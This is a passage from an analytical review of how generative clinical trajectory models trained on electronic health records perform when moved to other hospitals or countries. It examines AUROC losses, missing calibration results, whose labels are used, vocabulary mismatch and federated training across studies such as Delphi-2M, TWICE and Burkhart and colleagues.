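Shmatko and colleagues trained Delphi-2M, a model with only 2.2 million parameters, on 402,799 UK Biobank participants and validated it on another 100,639. In the validation group, its average AUROC for the next diagnosis was 0.76 when comparing people of the same sex and similar age. The AUROC was above 0.5 for 97% of diseases and was 0.97 for death.

In Britain, Delphi-2M predicted cardiovascular disease and dementia about as accurately as the risk scores doctors already use, and it predicted death more accurately than the usual scores. For diabetes, it did worse than HbA1c, a single blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months. Its detailed forecasts were less impressive. When Shmatko and colleagues simulated people's lives from the age of 60, about 17% of the predicted diagnoses in the first year were correct, compared with 12% to 13% for predictions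 from age and sex alone.

The Danish result should be compared with the average AUROC of 0.69 from a British test of the same design, not with the headline figure of 0.76. In the Danish test, Shmatko and colleagues gave the model each person's record up to 1 January 2016, ignored the rest of that year, and scored its forecasts on first diagnoses made in 2017. The British test used records up to July 2020 and diagnoses from July 2021 to July 2022. The gap of a year excludes the diagnoses that often follow within weeks of the last one, as doctors investigate the same illness. These are relatively easy to predict, and the headline figure includes them.

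The model's average AUC in Denmark was 0.67, across 796 diseases and 1.93 million people aged 50 to 80. That was 0.02 lower than on its original data, a loss of about a tenth of its margin over guessing.

Even these two tests don't match exactly. Most people in the British test were also in the training set, although training used no records from the test period. The British records also included weight, smoking and drinking, which the Danish registries lack. Both differences favour the British result, which makes the small gap between the results more impressive.

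Accuracy is modest in both countries, and some of it may reflect age, since a 78-year-old is more likely than a 52-year-old to develop most diseases. The 0.76 comes from comparisons within five-year age bands, but the paper's description of the later tests mentions no such bands.

Delphi-2M tended to predict the same diseases well in Britain and Denmark. The correlation between diseases' AUROCs in the two countries was 0.76 (95% interval 0.72 to 0.80). A disease's AUROC in Britain is therefore a useful but rough guide to its AUROC in Denmark, and leaves about 40% of the variation between diseases unexplained.

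### Why a country is not a hospital

Shmatko and colleagues simplified the Danish records by converting them to UK Biobank's format. They used a published mapping to convert diagnoses from before 1995, which were coded in ICD-8, an older edition of the International Classification of Diseases. They shortened every code to three characters and kept only the first occurrence of each disease, which left about six diagnoses per person.

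Records this simple avoid many of the obstacles to moving a model between hospitals. Delphi-2M uses no laboratory values, so it isn't affected when one hospital's typical results are higher than another's. It has no tokens for drugs or wards either, and both countries could express their diagnoses in the same international codes. The Danish registries also cover people's care at any hospital in the country, whereas one hospital's database usually misses care its patients receive elsewhere.

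The Danish result is also an average over the whole country. Delphi-2M could have done badly on patients at a few hospitals without changing the national figure much.

In other ways, testing a model abroad is the harder test. Denmark's population and health service differ from Britain's, and its registries cover everyone, while UK Biobank covers volunteers. The result is good evidence that diseases tend to follow one another in similar ways in the two countries, but much weaker evidence about models such as ETHOS, which predict the next hours or days from laboratory results and drug orders.

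### ETHOS-type rollouts at other hospitals

Renc and colleagues did not test either version of ETHOS at a second hospital. In *TWICE*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with a similar model. They trained a transformer with 79 million parameters on data from 127,332 intensive care patients at Mass General Brigham. Its input mostly follows the ETHOS scheme.

The model makes its forecasts 24 hours into an ICU stay, using 50 rollouts per patient and excluding any that end too early to show whether the event occurs. It forecasts most of the 19 events, such as low blood pressure or the start of mechanical ventilation, over the next day, and others, including death, over the rest of the stay.

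Lyu and colleagues also trained 144 supervised models on labelled stays from the same hospitals and chose the best, a gradient boosting model that uses summaries of the previous 24 hours. They then applied this model and TWICE to MIMIC-IV and eICU without retraining or recalibration, after translating the bedside measurements, laboratory results and drug orders into Mass General Brigham's codes. They did not translate diagnoses, procedures or the types of notes written, so both models had less information than at Mass General Brigham. Two tasks had no positive cases in the new data, which left 17 to evaluate.

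| Average AUROC over 17 tasks | Mass General Brigham | MIMIC-IV | eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TWICE, no labels | 0.830 | 0.737 | 0.763 |
| Supervised model, labels from Mass General Brigham | 0.829 | 0.741 | 0.734 |

TWICE's AUROC fell far more than Delphi-2M's. It dropped by 0.093 in MIMIC-IV and 0.067 in eICU, which is 28% and 20% of its margin over guessing. These drops are probably closer to what a hospital should expect from an imported model of this kind, because the test records are as detailed as those used in practice.

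Working without labels did not make the drop in performance worse. In MIMIC-IV, the supervised model's performance fell about as much as TWICE's, and the small difference between their scores could easily be due to chance. In eICU, the supervised model's performance fell more, and TWICE scored 0.029 higher (95% interval 0.011 to 0.048). TWICE had been slightly worse than the supervised model at predicting death in hospital on its home patients, but was better in eICU. On this evidence, the change of hospital is the main problem for zero-shot prediction, and the lack of labelled outcomes adds little.

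Lyu and colleagues suggest that the loss comes mostly from differences between the databases, since it affected both models. The missing inputs support this, and so does the fact that some tasks were scored only on patients who had the relevant measurement. Hospitals differ in whom they test, so the same task will include different kinds of patients at each hospital, and one group may be harder to rank.

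But the shared drop in performance could also arise because both models, trained on the same patients, learned patterns specific to Mass General Brigham. A supervised model trained on MIMIC-IV with the same inputs could help separate the two explanations. A score of only about 0.74 on these tasks would mean the tasks are harder at that hospital, while 0.83 would mean most of the drop comes from using a model trained elsewhere.

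TWICE did better in eICU than in MIMIC-IV, so geographic distance did not predict the size of the loss. MIMIC-IV comes from a hospital in Boston, where Mass General Brigham also treats patients, and the stays in the test began in 2017 or later, like those in the training data. The eICU stays come from across the United States and date from 2014 and 2015, before the training data began.

The eICU result applies to hospitals with fairly complete records. Lyu and colleagues used only the 133 of 208 hospitals that had charted heart rate for at least half of their stays and had recorded the names of ordered drugs for at least half. A hospital with patchier records might get worse forecasts than the average result suggests. They sampled 5,000 stays, an average of 38 per hospital, which is too few to measure accuracy at any single hospital.

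### A model that expected the wrong kind of record

A much sharper failure appears in another move from one hospital to many. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *FlatASCEND*, trained a smaller model on MIMIC-IV and applied it unchanged to all 208 eICU hospitals. They measured its perplexity, which is the inverse of the typical probability that a model gives to the token that really comes next:

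$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

On MIMIC-IV the perplexity was 6.3, so the actual next token typically had a probability of about 16%. On eICU it was 776, which corresponds to 0.13%. The vocabulary contains 220 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of 220. The transferred model did worse than that because it gave high probabilities to the wrong tokens.

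Sainsbury and colleagues attribute this mainly to the different mix of entries in the two datasets. Unknown codes can't explain it, since the model had a token for 99.3% of the eICU entries. But diagnoses make up 18.1% of the tokens in eICU and only 1.5% in MIMIC-IV, where laboratory results dominate. When the model continued an eICU patient's record, it generated almost no diagnoses.

This finding is compatible with the better results for TWICE, because perplexity measures how well a model predicts the contents of a record, not how well it ranks patients. A model could badly misestimate how often a hospital records diagnoses and still simulate more deaths for the sicker patients. Lyu and colleagues also left out diagnoses when they moved TWICE, which avoided the largest mismatch that Sainsbury and colleagues found. Still, errors in the mix of entries could accumulate over a rollout and distort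 the final risk estimate.

### HealthFormer and looser uses of "zero-shot"

Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology*, tested their model, HealthFormer, on people outside hospital. They trained it on more than 15,000 participants in a research project that records 667 measurements, including blood tests, sleep, body composition and continuous glucose readings. They then froze the model and applied it to four other groups of research participants.

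| New group | Measurements shared with the training data | Median correlation between predicted and actual values |
|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 74 | 0.52 |
| NHANES, a US health survey | 37 | 0.39 |
| Framingham Heart Study | 8 | 0.45 |
| Israeli nutrition trial | 29 | 0.70 |

The median at the original site was also 0.52, but it was calculated over 338 measurements, so the two figures are not directly comparable. These predictions are strict zero-shot transfer, but they are of measurements such as weight and cholesterol rather than future illness.

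The disease forecasts in the same paper used labels. According to the abstract, HealthFormer, without task-specific training, improved prediction for 27 of 30 diseases and causes of death. But Lutsker and colleagues made those predictions by fitting a survival model to the outcomes of UK Biobank participants, using HealthFormer's internal representation as input, so the method is a probe trained with labels from the target population. Transfer to a research cohort is also easier than transfer to a hospital in one respect, because staff measure participants according to a protocol and a missing test is therefore less likely to reflect a doctor's opinion of the patient.

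"Zero-shot" can also mean only that a model has had no training at the test site. *ICare-DT* (2026) uses the term for models trained on eICU and applied to MIMIC-III without fine-tuning, which predicted death with AUROCs of 0.762 to 0.808. Those models, an earlier version of the one the paper mainly describes, had components designed to predict the timing of outcomes, so their training may well have targeted death directly. The result is encouraging for transfer between intensive care databases, but it isn't clear evidence of strict zero-shot transfer.

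### The missing calibration results

Before acting on these forecasts, a hospital would also need to know whether they are calibrated, for example whether about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% go on to have the event. None of the main papers reports calibration at a new site.

- **RAVEN:** Gao and colleagues report only AUROCs for Stanford.
- **Delphi-2M:** In Britain, the predicted rates closely matched the observed ones. Shmatko and colleagues describe a similar check for their later tests, but the main paper gives no result for Denmark.
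- **TWICE:** At Mass General Brigham, the expected calibration error was 3.0 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the supervised model. Lyu and colleagues report AUROC and AUPRC for MIMIC-IV and eICU, but not calibration.
- **HealthFormer:** The results for the four outside groups are mainly correlations, which can be high even if every prediction is too large. In the nutrition trial, Lutsker and colleagues also measured the size of the errors. For nine of ten biomarkers, the predicted changes were closer to the truth than an assumption of no change.
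- **FlatASCEND:** The transfer results describe the simulated records, so they contain no patient risks to check.

Delphi-2M's good calibration in the population it was trained on is little evidence that it is well calibrated in Denmark. It was trained on data from volunteers who are healthier than the general population, so it may predict too little disease for the average Dane. It also learned to predict many more hospital diagnoses for people who already have one. Because the Danish diagnoses come from hospital and death registers, this could make its predictions too high. An AUROC of 0.67 is compatible with either error, or with the two cancelling out.

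Checking calibration would not require any new data. A calibration curve uses each patient's predicted risk and whether the event occurred, which researchers already need to calculate an AUROC.

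## Tests that move the model but still use labels

RAVEN at Stanford and Delphi-2M in Denmark had no labelled outcomes to learn from. Most researchers who move a trajectory model to another hospital give themselves more help, by training a classifier somewhere along the way. It is usually a linear probe in the form of a logistic regression:

$$\hat p=\sigma(b+w\cdot h)$$

Here $h$ is the list of numbers with which the network summarises a patient, and $w$ and $b$ are weights fitted to labelled patients.

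The labelled patients can come from either the source or the target hospital. If they come from the source hospital, the target hospital receives a finished model that it could use immediately, so the test is zero-shot by site but not by task. If they come from the target hospital, only the pretrained network is transferred. This tests whether the network's summaries are useful to a hospital that already has labelled outcomes and could have trained its own model.

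Whether the classifier is fitted at the source or the target can change the evaluation's result a great deal. Suppose again that the source hospital orders lactate tests only for patients who worry its doctors, while the target tests everyone. A classifier fitted at the source will put a large weight on the test order, which is uninformative at the target. A classifier fitted at the target on the same network would rely on the lactate value instead.

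### Whose labels?

Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024), in *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, applied Stanford's model to data from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto and to MIMIC-IV. Burkhart and colleagues (2025) moved a model and its classifiers from Boston to Chicago. Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, exchanged models among three American health systems. Jang, Yoon and Lee (2025), in *PULSE-ICU*, applied a Boston model to three outside collections of intensive care data, and *ICare-DT* describes a model that was moved from the many hospitals in eICU to Boston.

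| Test | Network trained on | Labels from | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, network as supplied | Stanford | Target | Toronto, Boston |
| Guo and colleagues, continued pretraining | Stanford, then target | Target | Toronto, Boston |
| Burkhart and colleagues, 2025 | Boston | Boston | Chicago |
| Burkhart and colleagues, 2025, local fine-tuning | Boston, then Chicago | Boston, then Chicago | Chicago |
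| Burkhart and colleagues, 2026, networks | One of three systems | Target, almost certainly | The other two |
| Burkhart and colleagues, 2026, LightGBM | No network | Source | The other two |
| Jang and colleagues, "zero-shot" | Boston | Boston | HiRID, eICU, PhysioNet 2012 |
| *ICare-DT*, without refitting | eICU | eICU | Boston |

### Boston's classifiers in Chicago

In the clearest test of a finished model, Burkhart and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 289,677 Boston stays, using the architecture of the language model Llama 3.2. They fitted logistic regressions to its summaries of the first 24 hours of each stay, then applied the transformer and the regressions to 53,991 stays at the University of Chicago. They also fine-tuned the whole transformer, first on Boston labels alone and then on a small number of Chicago stays as well.

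| AUROC | Boston, logistic regression | Chicago, same model | Chicago, after fine-tuning in Boston | Chicago, after further fine-tuning in Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.902 | 0.878 | 0.914 | 0.892 |
| Stay longer than 7 days | 0.783 | 0.651 | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| ICU admission after the first day | 0.795 | 0.529 | 0.615 | 0.766 |
| Ventilation after the first day | 0.853 | 0.610 | 0.675 | 0.808 |

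The model predicted death almost as well after the move as before, but its predictions of ICU admission became nearly useless. Chance can't explain that drop, because roughly 2,200 of the Chicago stays involved a first ICU admission after the first day.

Fine-tuning on Boston labels helped far more in Chicago than in Boston. For long stays, it raised the AUROC from 0.783 to 0.789 in Boston and from 0.651 to 0.750 in Chicago. Someone choosing between the two methods on Boston results alone would have had little reason to prefer fine-tuning.

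Further fine-tuning on Chicago labels greatly improved the two worst predictions but slightly worsened the other two, death and long stays. Unusual training patients are a more likely cause of the decline than a shortage of examples, which might explain the result for death (only about 150 in the local training set) but is a poor explanation for long stays (about 1,800). Burkhart and colleagues used the first 5% of patients to appear in the Chicago data, all of whom first arrived between 1 March and 5 April 2020, as the pandemic was disrupting the hospital. People who are admitted often tend to appear early in any such dataset, and these 5% of patients account for nearly 11% of the stays.

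The pandemic complicates the comparison because the Chicago data run from March 2020 to March 2022, whereas Burkhart and colleagues describe the Boston data as pre-pandemic. Rules for admitting patients to intensive care and for ventilating them changed in those years, so a Boston model might also have failed on those two outcomes in Boston during the pandemic. Testing it on Chicago patients from before March 2020 would have separated the effects of place and period. Without such a test, the fall from 0.795 to 0.529 is a rough upper bound on the effect of changing hospitals here.

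The group also tried to detect unfamiliar patients automatically. They trained an isolation forest on the network's summaries of Boston patients. This algorithm flags a case as unusual if a few random cuts through the data are enough to separate it from the rest. It flagged 9% of stays in the Boston test set and 48% of those in Chicago, so it worked as a warning about the hospital. But it was close to useless for judging individual predictions, because the Boston classifiers did almost as badly on the unflagged Chicago patients as on the flagged ones. For ventilation, the AUROC was 0.615 among the unflagged stays and 0.610 among the flagged ones.

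### "Zero-shot" with labels from the source

Jang and colleagues pretrained their network by hiding events and values in 57,726 MIMIC-IV intensive care stays and having the network fill them in. They then fine-tuned it with Boston labels for 18 prediction tasks. They use "zero-shot" to mean applying the fine-tuned model to other data without training it again. They also use the term for a test on MIMIC-IV that cuts the number of clinical variables from 951 to 72 but involves no new task or hospital.

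The model's average AUROC was about 0.65 on the outside data, which came from HiRID (a Swiss intensive care database), eICU and PhysioNet 2012. The researchers then fine-tuned it on small samples from each. In HiRID, fine-tuning on 1% of the labelled data, or roughly 300 stays, raised the AUROC to between 0.81 and 0.86, depending on which part of the record they used as input.

The network can't have learned much medicine from so few patients. It probably already contained most of the useful information, and the local sample corrected how the model turned that information into a prediction. The same explanation seems to fit the rise in Chicago from 0.615 to 0.766 for ICU admission.

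The benefit of pretraining also shrank as local data grew. With 30% of the target's labelled data, the pretrained model outperformed a model trained from scratch on all of that data, except in eICU, which has 127,549 stays, enough for a model trained from scratch to do well.

*ICare-DT* used "zero-shot" in much the same sense for its earlier transfer runs, on MIMIC-III. It describes its main transfer test, on 14,211 MIMIC-IV stays, more accurately as "without refitting". The researchers had trained the model on eICU to forecast whether a vital sign such as heart rate would cross its average value before the patient left the unit or died, so the outcomes were part of its training.

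The researchers tested whether the model's forecasts improve as it reads more of a patient's record. At the new hospital, in Boston, they improved in 8 of the 9 settings tested, by 0.025 to 0.114 AUROC over the model's own forecast from the sixth hour of the stay. The researchers also compared the later forecasts with a much simpler predictor, the patient's last measured value. On eICU, the model beat this predictor in 11 of 12 settings. In Boston, it was better in one setting, worse in two and not clearly different in the other six. More data still helped the model at the new hospital, but most of its advantage over the last measured value was gone.

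### Stanford's network with local classifiers

Guo and colleagues transferred only the pretrained network, CLMBR-T-base, which Stanford released with EHRSHOT. They fitted logistic regressions to its summaries of patient records at each target hospital. The eight outcomes were death in hospital, a long stay, readmission within 30 days and five abnormal laboratory results. The Toronto data covered 37,960 patients with a median age of 7, and the Boston data covered 44,055 with a median age of 56.

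| Mean AUROC over eight tasks | Toronto | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting trained locally | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Stanford network as supplied, local classifier | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| Stanford network after continued pretraining, local classifier | 0.901 | 0.848 |

The network as supplied scored higher than local gradient boosting at both hospitals, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.23). In Toronto, most of the gap comes from one task, hyponatraemia (a dangerously low level of sodium), where the network scored 0.925 and gradient boosting scored 0.783 (interval 0.579 to 0.957). Only 92 Toronto patients had the condition. The network's average advantage over the other seven tasks is about 0.01.

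Gradient boosting predicted long stays better than the Stanford model at both hospitals, by 0.051 in Toronto and 0.039 in Boston. Networks that Guo and colleagues pretrained from scratch at each hospital also did worse than gradient boosting on this task, so the move from Stanford isn't the main reason for the gap.

The choice of imported network also matters. The Toronto and Boston networks, each moved to the other hospital, did significantly worse there than Stanford's. Averaging their scores over the eight tasks gives about 0.85 for the Boston network in Toronto, level with local gradient boosting, and 0.78 for the Toronto network in Boston, below local gradient boosting. The Toronto network was trained on children, so using it for adults is a severe test, but the result shows that an imported network can do worse than a local model without one, even when local labels are used to adapt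 its predictions.

The Stanford network performed well considering how much of each record it skipped. It lacked tokens for many local codes, so it processed 51% fewer coded events than a locally trained network in Toronto and 31% fewer in Boston.

#### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining trains the network further to predict the next event, this time on the target hospital's own records. It needs no labels, but it requires computing equipment and access to the full records. After this step, the Stanford network significantly outperformed gradient boosting at both hospitals (p = 0.002 and 0.006).

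After continued pretraining on the target hospital's records, Stanford's network also did about as well as a network trained only on those records. Starting from Stanford's network therefore mainly reduced the data and training time needed. Continued pretraining on 10% of the local records in Toronto, or 40% in Boston, produced results that did not differ significantly from those of a local network trained on all of them. With all the records, continued pretraining was 70% faster than training from scratch in Toronto and 58% faster in Boston.

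A hospital with very few records gains more from an outside network. When Guo and colleagues cut the data for the local network to 1% in Toronto or 0.1% in Boston, the Stanford network did significantly better than the local one, even as supplied. With 80% or more of the Toronto data, the local network did significantly better than the Stanford network as supplied.

#### How few labels are enough

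The group also limited the number of labelled examples, from 1,024 down to 2. Across these tests, the Stanford network as supplied exceeded gradient boosting's AUROC by 13% on average, and the version with continued pretraining exceeded it by 19%. With 128 labelled examples, that second version matched the average AUROC of gradient boosting trained on all the available labels, which were more than a hundred times as many.

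Half of the 128 examples are patients who had the outcome, which makes them harder to collect than they may sound. At Toronto's rate of hyponatraemia, a hospital would have to go through the records of about 26,000 patients to find 64 cases. Needing so few examples does save work when the outcome is common. When it is rare, the hospital still has to wait for enough cases to occur, and zero-shot prediction is meant to solve that shortage.

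Local labels also help with calibration, a benefit that strict zero-shot transfer lacks. Guo and colleagues report an expected calibration error for the Stanford network of 0.5 percentage points in Toronto and 0.7 in Boston, against about 1.5 for gradient boosting. A logistic regression fitted to local patients learns the local frequency of the outcome through its constant term $b$, which almost guarantees good average calibration. These figures are therefore not evidence that rollouts from an imported model would be well calibrated.

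### Three health systems

The 2026 study by Burkhart and colleagues is the largest exchange of this kind, covering 122,251 patients who entered intensive care within a day of arriving at the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine or Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The researchers trained a separate 77-million-parameter network on each system's records and used the first 24 hours of a stay to predict 12 later events, including death, ventilation and very low blood pressure. For each event, they excluded patients who had already had it. For comparison, they trained LightGBM, a widely used gradient boosting program, on counts of each patient's tokens.

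The networks' average AUROC was 0.810 at their home system and 0.785 at the other two, a loss of 0.025. LightGBM's AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.715, a loss of 0.079 before rounding. Burkhart and colleagues conclude that generative pretraining makes models substantially more transportable.

The conclusion holds only if both kinds of model were adapted equally to the target hospital, and LightGBM was not adapted at all. It has no separate network to carry over, so refitting it on the target's labels would produce a new model trained at the target hospital.

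These tests almost certainly used labels from the target hospital. Burkhart and colleagues describe fitting the logistic regressions on "each respective training set", using summaries from the network they were testing, which suggests but doesn't prove that the training patients came from the target hospital. Cotorra, the package they used to train the networks, provides clearer evidence. Its command for scoring outcomes fits a classifier on the training patients of one dataset and applies it to the held-out patients of the same dataset. Cotorra's *Transfer learning*, a worked recipe for moving a network between hospitals, has the user run this command on each target dataset in turn.

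On that reading, 0.025 is the loss when a hospital uses another hospital's network but has thousands of labelled patients of its own, and 0.079 is the loss when it uses the other hospital's entire model. The difference between these losses mixes the effect of pretraining with the effect of local labels, and the published averages can't be used to separate the two.

A hospital with labels would want to know whether an imported network beats the model it could build itself, and the study includes that comparison.

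| Mean AUROC over 12 outcomes | University of Chicago | Northwestern | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM from the other two systems | 0.707, 0.723 | 0.730, 0.735 | 0.685, 0.707 |
| Networks from the other two systems, local classifier | 0.776, 0.784 | 0.784, 0.796 | 0.781, 0.790 |
| LightGBM trained locally | 0.787 | 0.793 | 0.800 |
| Network trained locally, local classifier | 0.801 | 0.809 | 0.821 |

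Local LightGBM did better than the imported network in five of the six cases, though mostly by very little. Its advantage was clearer in average AUPRC (0.345 against 0.315). A hospital with this many labelled patients would therefore gain no accuracy by importing a network instead of training LightGBM on its own data.

All six imported networks still gave better results than a local logistic regression that used the tokens directly, by between 0.005 and 0.038. Both methods used the same type of classifier and the same local patients, so this is fair evidence that what a network learns in one hospital helps to describe patients in another.

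Testing whether pretraining itself makes predictions more portable would require fitting the classifiers at the source and applying them unchanged at the target. The closest evidence is the TWICE study by Lyu and colleagues, in which neither model had target labels. The rollout model lost less performance than the supervised one only in eICU, where its advantage was about 0.027, half the difference between 0.025 and 0.079.

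### Why the Chicago results are so different

Both Burkhart studies used a network trained on Boston data to predict ventilation after the first day for patients at the University of Chicago. The AUROC there was 0.610 in the 2025 study. In the 2026 study it was 0.793, close to the 0.822 of a network trained on Chicago data.

The source of the labels probably accounts for much of this difference. The 2026 result is similar to the 0.808 that Burkhart and colleagues obtained in 2025 after fine-tuning on Chicago labels. The 2026 study also found large losses when it used Boston labels. LightGBM trained in Boston predicted ventilation with an AUROC of 0.869 there and 0.726 in Chicago, while logistic regression on the tokens fell from 0.853 to 0.688.

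Those scores are still well above 0.610, so the labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The patients also differed, as the 2025 study included all adults who stayed at least a day, most of whom were never in intensive care. The two hospitals recorded very different amounts about them, with the first day producing an average of 97 tokens in Boston and 405 in Chicago. Boston patients whom the isolation forest did not flag typically had about 62 tokens. Those it flagged had about 467, and 87% of them were in intensive care on the first day. A routine Chicago patient, with around 350 tokens, therefore had a record nearly as long as a Boston intensive care patient's.

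A Boston classifier could go wrong in predicting which of these patients would need intensive care later. The 2026 study included only patients already in intensive care, whom hospitals everywhere monitor closely. Its Chicago records averaged 652 tokens and its Boston records 355, a ratio of 1.8, compared with 4.2 in the 2025 study.

The admission dates also matter. In their 2026 study, Burkhart and colleagues used Chicago admissions from 2018 to 2024 and tested on the most recent fifth, whereas all the Chicago patients in the 2025 study came from the first two years of the pandemic.

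Finally, the two studies tested different outcomes. Admission to intensive care, which had the worst result in the 2025 study, was not among the 12 outcomes in the 2026 study. Eight of those 12 were laboratory results or vital signs beyond a fixed limit, which depend less on a hospital's policies than the decision to move a patient to intensive care. Predictions of death transferred well in both studies. In the 2026 study, the Boston network scored 0.905 for death in Chicago, and Chicago's own network scored 0.906.

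Despite the pandemic, the 2025 study is more relevant to a hospital that wants to use an imported classifier without collecting labels, because the 2026 averages apply to a hospital that has already collected them.

### Pooled and federated training

In the 2026 study, Burkhart and colleagues also trained a network on the pooled records of all three systems, which raised the average AUROC from 0.810 to 0.816. The University of Chicago had the fewest patients, and pooling provided more than five times as many for training, but the AUROC there rose only from 0.801 to 0.805, well within the margin of error.

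Much of the apparent benefit of adding other hospitals' patients may have come from longer training. In an earlier comparison in the same study, pooling raised the Chicago result from 0.770 to 0.790. Each network passed over its data only once, so the pooled network got much more training as well as more varied patients. When both networks made five passes, with some changes meant to prevent overfitting, the gain shrank to 0.004.

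Hospitals often can't pool their records, for legal and privacy reasons. Federated learning lets them train a shared network without doing so. In the basic method, known as FedAvg, each hospital $k$ trains its own copy of the network and sends the resulting weights $\theta_k$ to a central server. The server combines them into a weighted average,

$$\theta=\sum_k a_k\theta_k,\qquad \sum_k a_k=1$$

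and returns it to the hospitals as the starting point for the next round. The patient records never leave the hospital.

Burkhart and colleagues ran ten rounds, and each hospital used a tenth of its data per round. The average AUROC was 0.781, compared with 0.800 for pooled training, which also made a single pass over the data. A variant that carries some momentum over from one round to the next came slightly closer, at about 0.784. Five rounds were nearly as good as ten, and fifty were no better, so the hospitals would not need to exchange weights often. A third method, FedAdam, did much worse, scoring 0.13 to 0.17 below pooled training.

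Federated training preserved most of the pooled network's performance, as they say, but pooling had improved performance only slightly. Networks trained on one system's data, also with a single pass, averaged 0.787. Pooling added 0.013, and the better of the two averaging methods lost about 0.016, so the hospitals taking part would on average have done as well by training alone.

The exception is a hospital with little data. Burkhart and colleagues trained local networks on progressively larger samples and compared them with a federated network from the other two systems. The outside network was generally better at first, and the local one caught up after roughly 3,000 patients, with some variation between hospitals. They describe limiting the patients used to train the local network but mention no matching limit on the labels used to fit the classifiers. A hospital new to these models would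 be short of both patients and labels, so its own network could catch up at a quite different point.

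## Why predictions get worse at another hospital

When a model moves to a new hospital, the codes, measurements, care protocols, record-keeping and patients all change at once, so a transfer test measures only their combined effect. To learn how much one of them matters, researchers would have to change it and hold the others constant. They have rarely done this, so most of the evidence on causes is indirect.

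### Codes the model has never seen

A trajectory model has a fixed vocabulary, and an event outside it is either replaced with a generic "unknown" token or left out. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that CLMBR-T-base, the Stanford network, keeps only the 65,536 most frequent codes because a 16-bit number can't index more. The network also stores diagnoses as concepts from SNOMED, a clinical terminology, so a hospital that uses ICD codes has to translate them first.

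The Toronto group that tested Stanford's network has since measured a much larger mismatch. In *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained eight networks on the records of 2 million patients at the Hospital for Sick Children, then applied them to Boston's MIMIC-IV records without further training. The Toronto vocabulary had no token for 69.8% of the Boston events, and for more than 85% of those without a numerical value. The researchers then fitted logistic regressions to the networks' summaries, using Boston labels for 13 outcomes. The best Toronto network reached an average AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.842 for a network trained from scratch in Boston.

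If nothing else about the move improved performance, losing seven-tenths of the events therefore reduced it by at most 0.027, or 8% of the margin over guessing. That drop also includes any effect of moving from children with a median age of 7 to adults with a median age of 54. As Guo and colleagues say, the test can't separate the effect of vocabulary from that of population or institution.

The loss was probably so small partly because the most useful events remained known. If more than 85% of the other events were unknown, then less than 69.8% of numerical results must have been unknown. Ten of the 13 outcomes were abnormal laboratory results, and earlier laboratory results are the obvious predictors.

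Medical records are also highly redundant. *Representation Before Training* (Lee, Solo and colleagues, 2026) compared networks trained on the original MIMIC-IV data with networks trained on the same data converted to CLIF, a common format for intensive care data that clinicians designed. The conversion removed 71.4% of the tokens and 97.8% of the vocabulary, yet predictions improved significantly in four of eight groups of outcomes and got worse in two. Much of a raw record is therefore unnecessary for these tasks. However, experts chose what to remove, which is less harmful than losing whatever another hospital happens to code differently.

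The Boston labels must have helped too. If the missing events distorted the network's summaries consistently, a classifier fitted in Boston could correct for the distortion. Guo and colleagues compared the Toronto networks with networks trained in Boston, but not with a simple local model. In the group's 2024 study, gradient boosting trained in Boston averaged 0.807 on eight similar outcomes, so the imported network may have contributed less to the score of 0.815 than it seems.

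I don't expect rollouts to be as robust, but Guo and colleagues did not test them. Suppose a Boston patient has 100 events on the first day and the network recognises 30. In Toronto, a patient with 30 events in a day was probably not very ill. A classifier fitted in Boston learns that 30 recognised events is normal there. A rollout is not fitted to Boston data, so it may simulate the future of a mildly ill patient and underestimate the risk.

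Rollouts also have to generate the outcome, whereas a probe can predict any outcome for which the hospital has labels. If the source hospital never recorded the start of dialysis, no simulated patient will start dialysis, however ill the real patient is. If the two hospitals record it under different codes, someone has to match the codes before the forecast can be interpreted.

Good coverage isn't sufficient either, as FlatASCEND's failure on eICU showed. None of these studies isolates the effect of missing vocabulary on rollouts. Testing it would take little effort. Researchers could delete every kind of event that would be unknown elsewhere from the home hospital's test records, rerun the rollouts and compare the results. *PORTER* (2026) comes closest to this test. Its model uses text descriptions of events instead of fixed tokens and reached 0.848 on records with unseen codes.

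Translating codes into a common format such as CLIF also loses information. Burkhart and colleagues point out that CLIF gives potassium the same token whether it was measured in whole blood or serum, although the distinction helps doctors tell a life-threatening level from an artefact of the sample. CLIF also had no category for thyroid tests at the time of their 2025 study.

### One lactate result, two possible tokens

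Even when both hospitals have a token for a test, it may not mean the same thing at each. In the example of the two invented hospitals, A measures lactate only in patients who worry its doctors, while B measures it in everyone, so A's results tend to be higher. A's top tenth starts at 8.0 mmol/L and B's at 2.8. A result between 3.0 and 3.6 therefore falls in the sixth band at A but in the top tenth at B.

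A patient at hospital B has a lactate of 3.4, and 8% of such patients there die. The model comes from hospital A, so the engineers at B must choose between A's cut-points and their own.

| | Cut-points frozen from A | Cut-points relearned at B |
|---|---|---|
| Token for a result of 3.4 | Q6 | Q10 |
| What that token meant at A | 3.0 to 3.6, in a patient already causing concern | above 8.0 |
| Share of such patients who died at A | 20% | 55% |

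If the cut-points from hospital A are kept at hospital B, each token still stands for the right lactate values. But doctors at A ordered the test when they suspected illness, while B runs it routinely, so the model overestimates the risk for B's patients. Most of B's results also fall into A's lowest bands, where the model can no longer tell them apart. Relearning the cut-points at B spreads its results evenly over the ten tokens, but the model then treats a moderately raised lactate as an extreme one.

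Relearning the cut-points can be the better choice. If B tested the same kinds of patients as A on an analyser that reads 20% lower, a result's rank would be a better guide than its value, so relearned cut-points would fix the problem. But B's distribution of results doesn't show whether its patients are healthier, its doctors order more tests or its machine is different. In practice, the better choice may vary from test to test.

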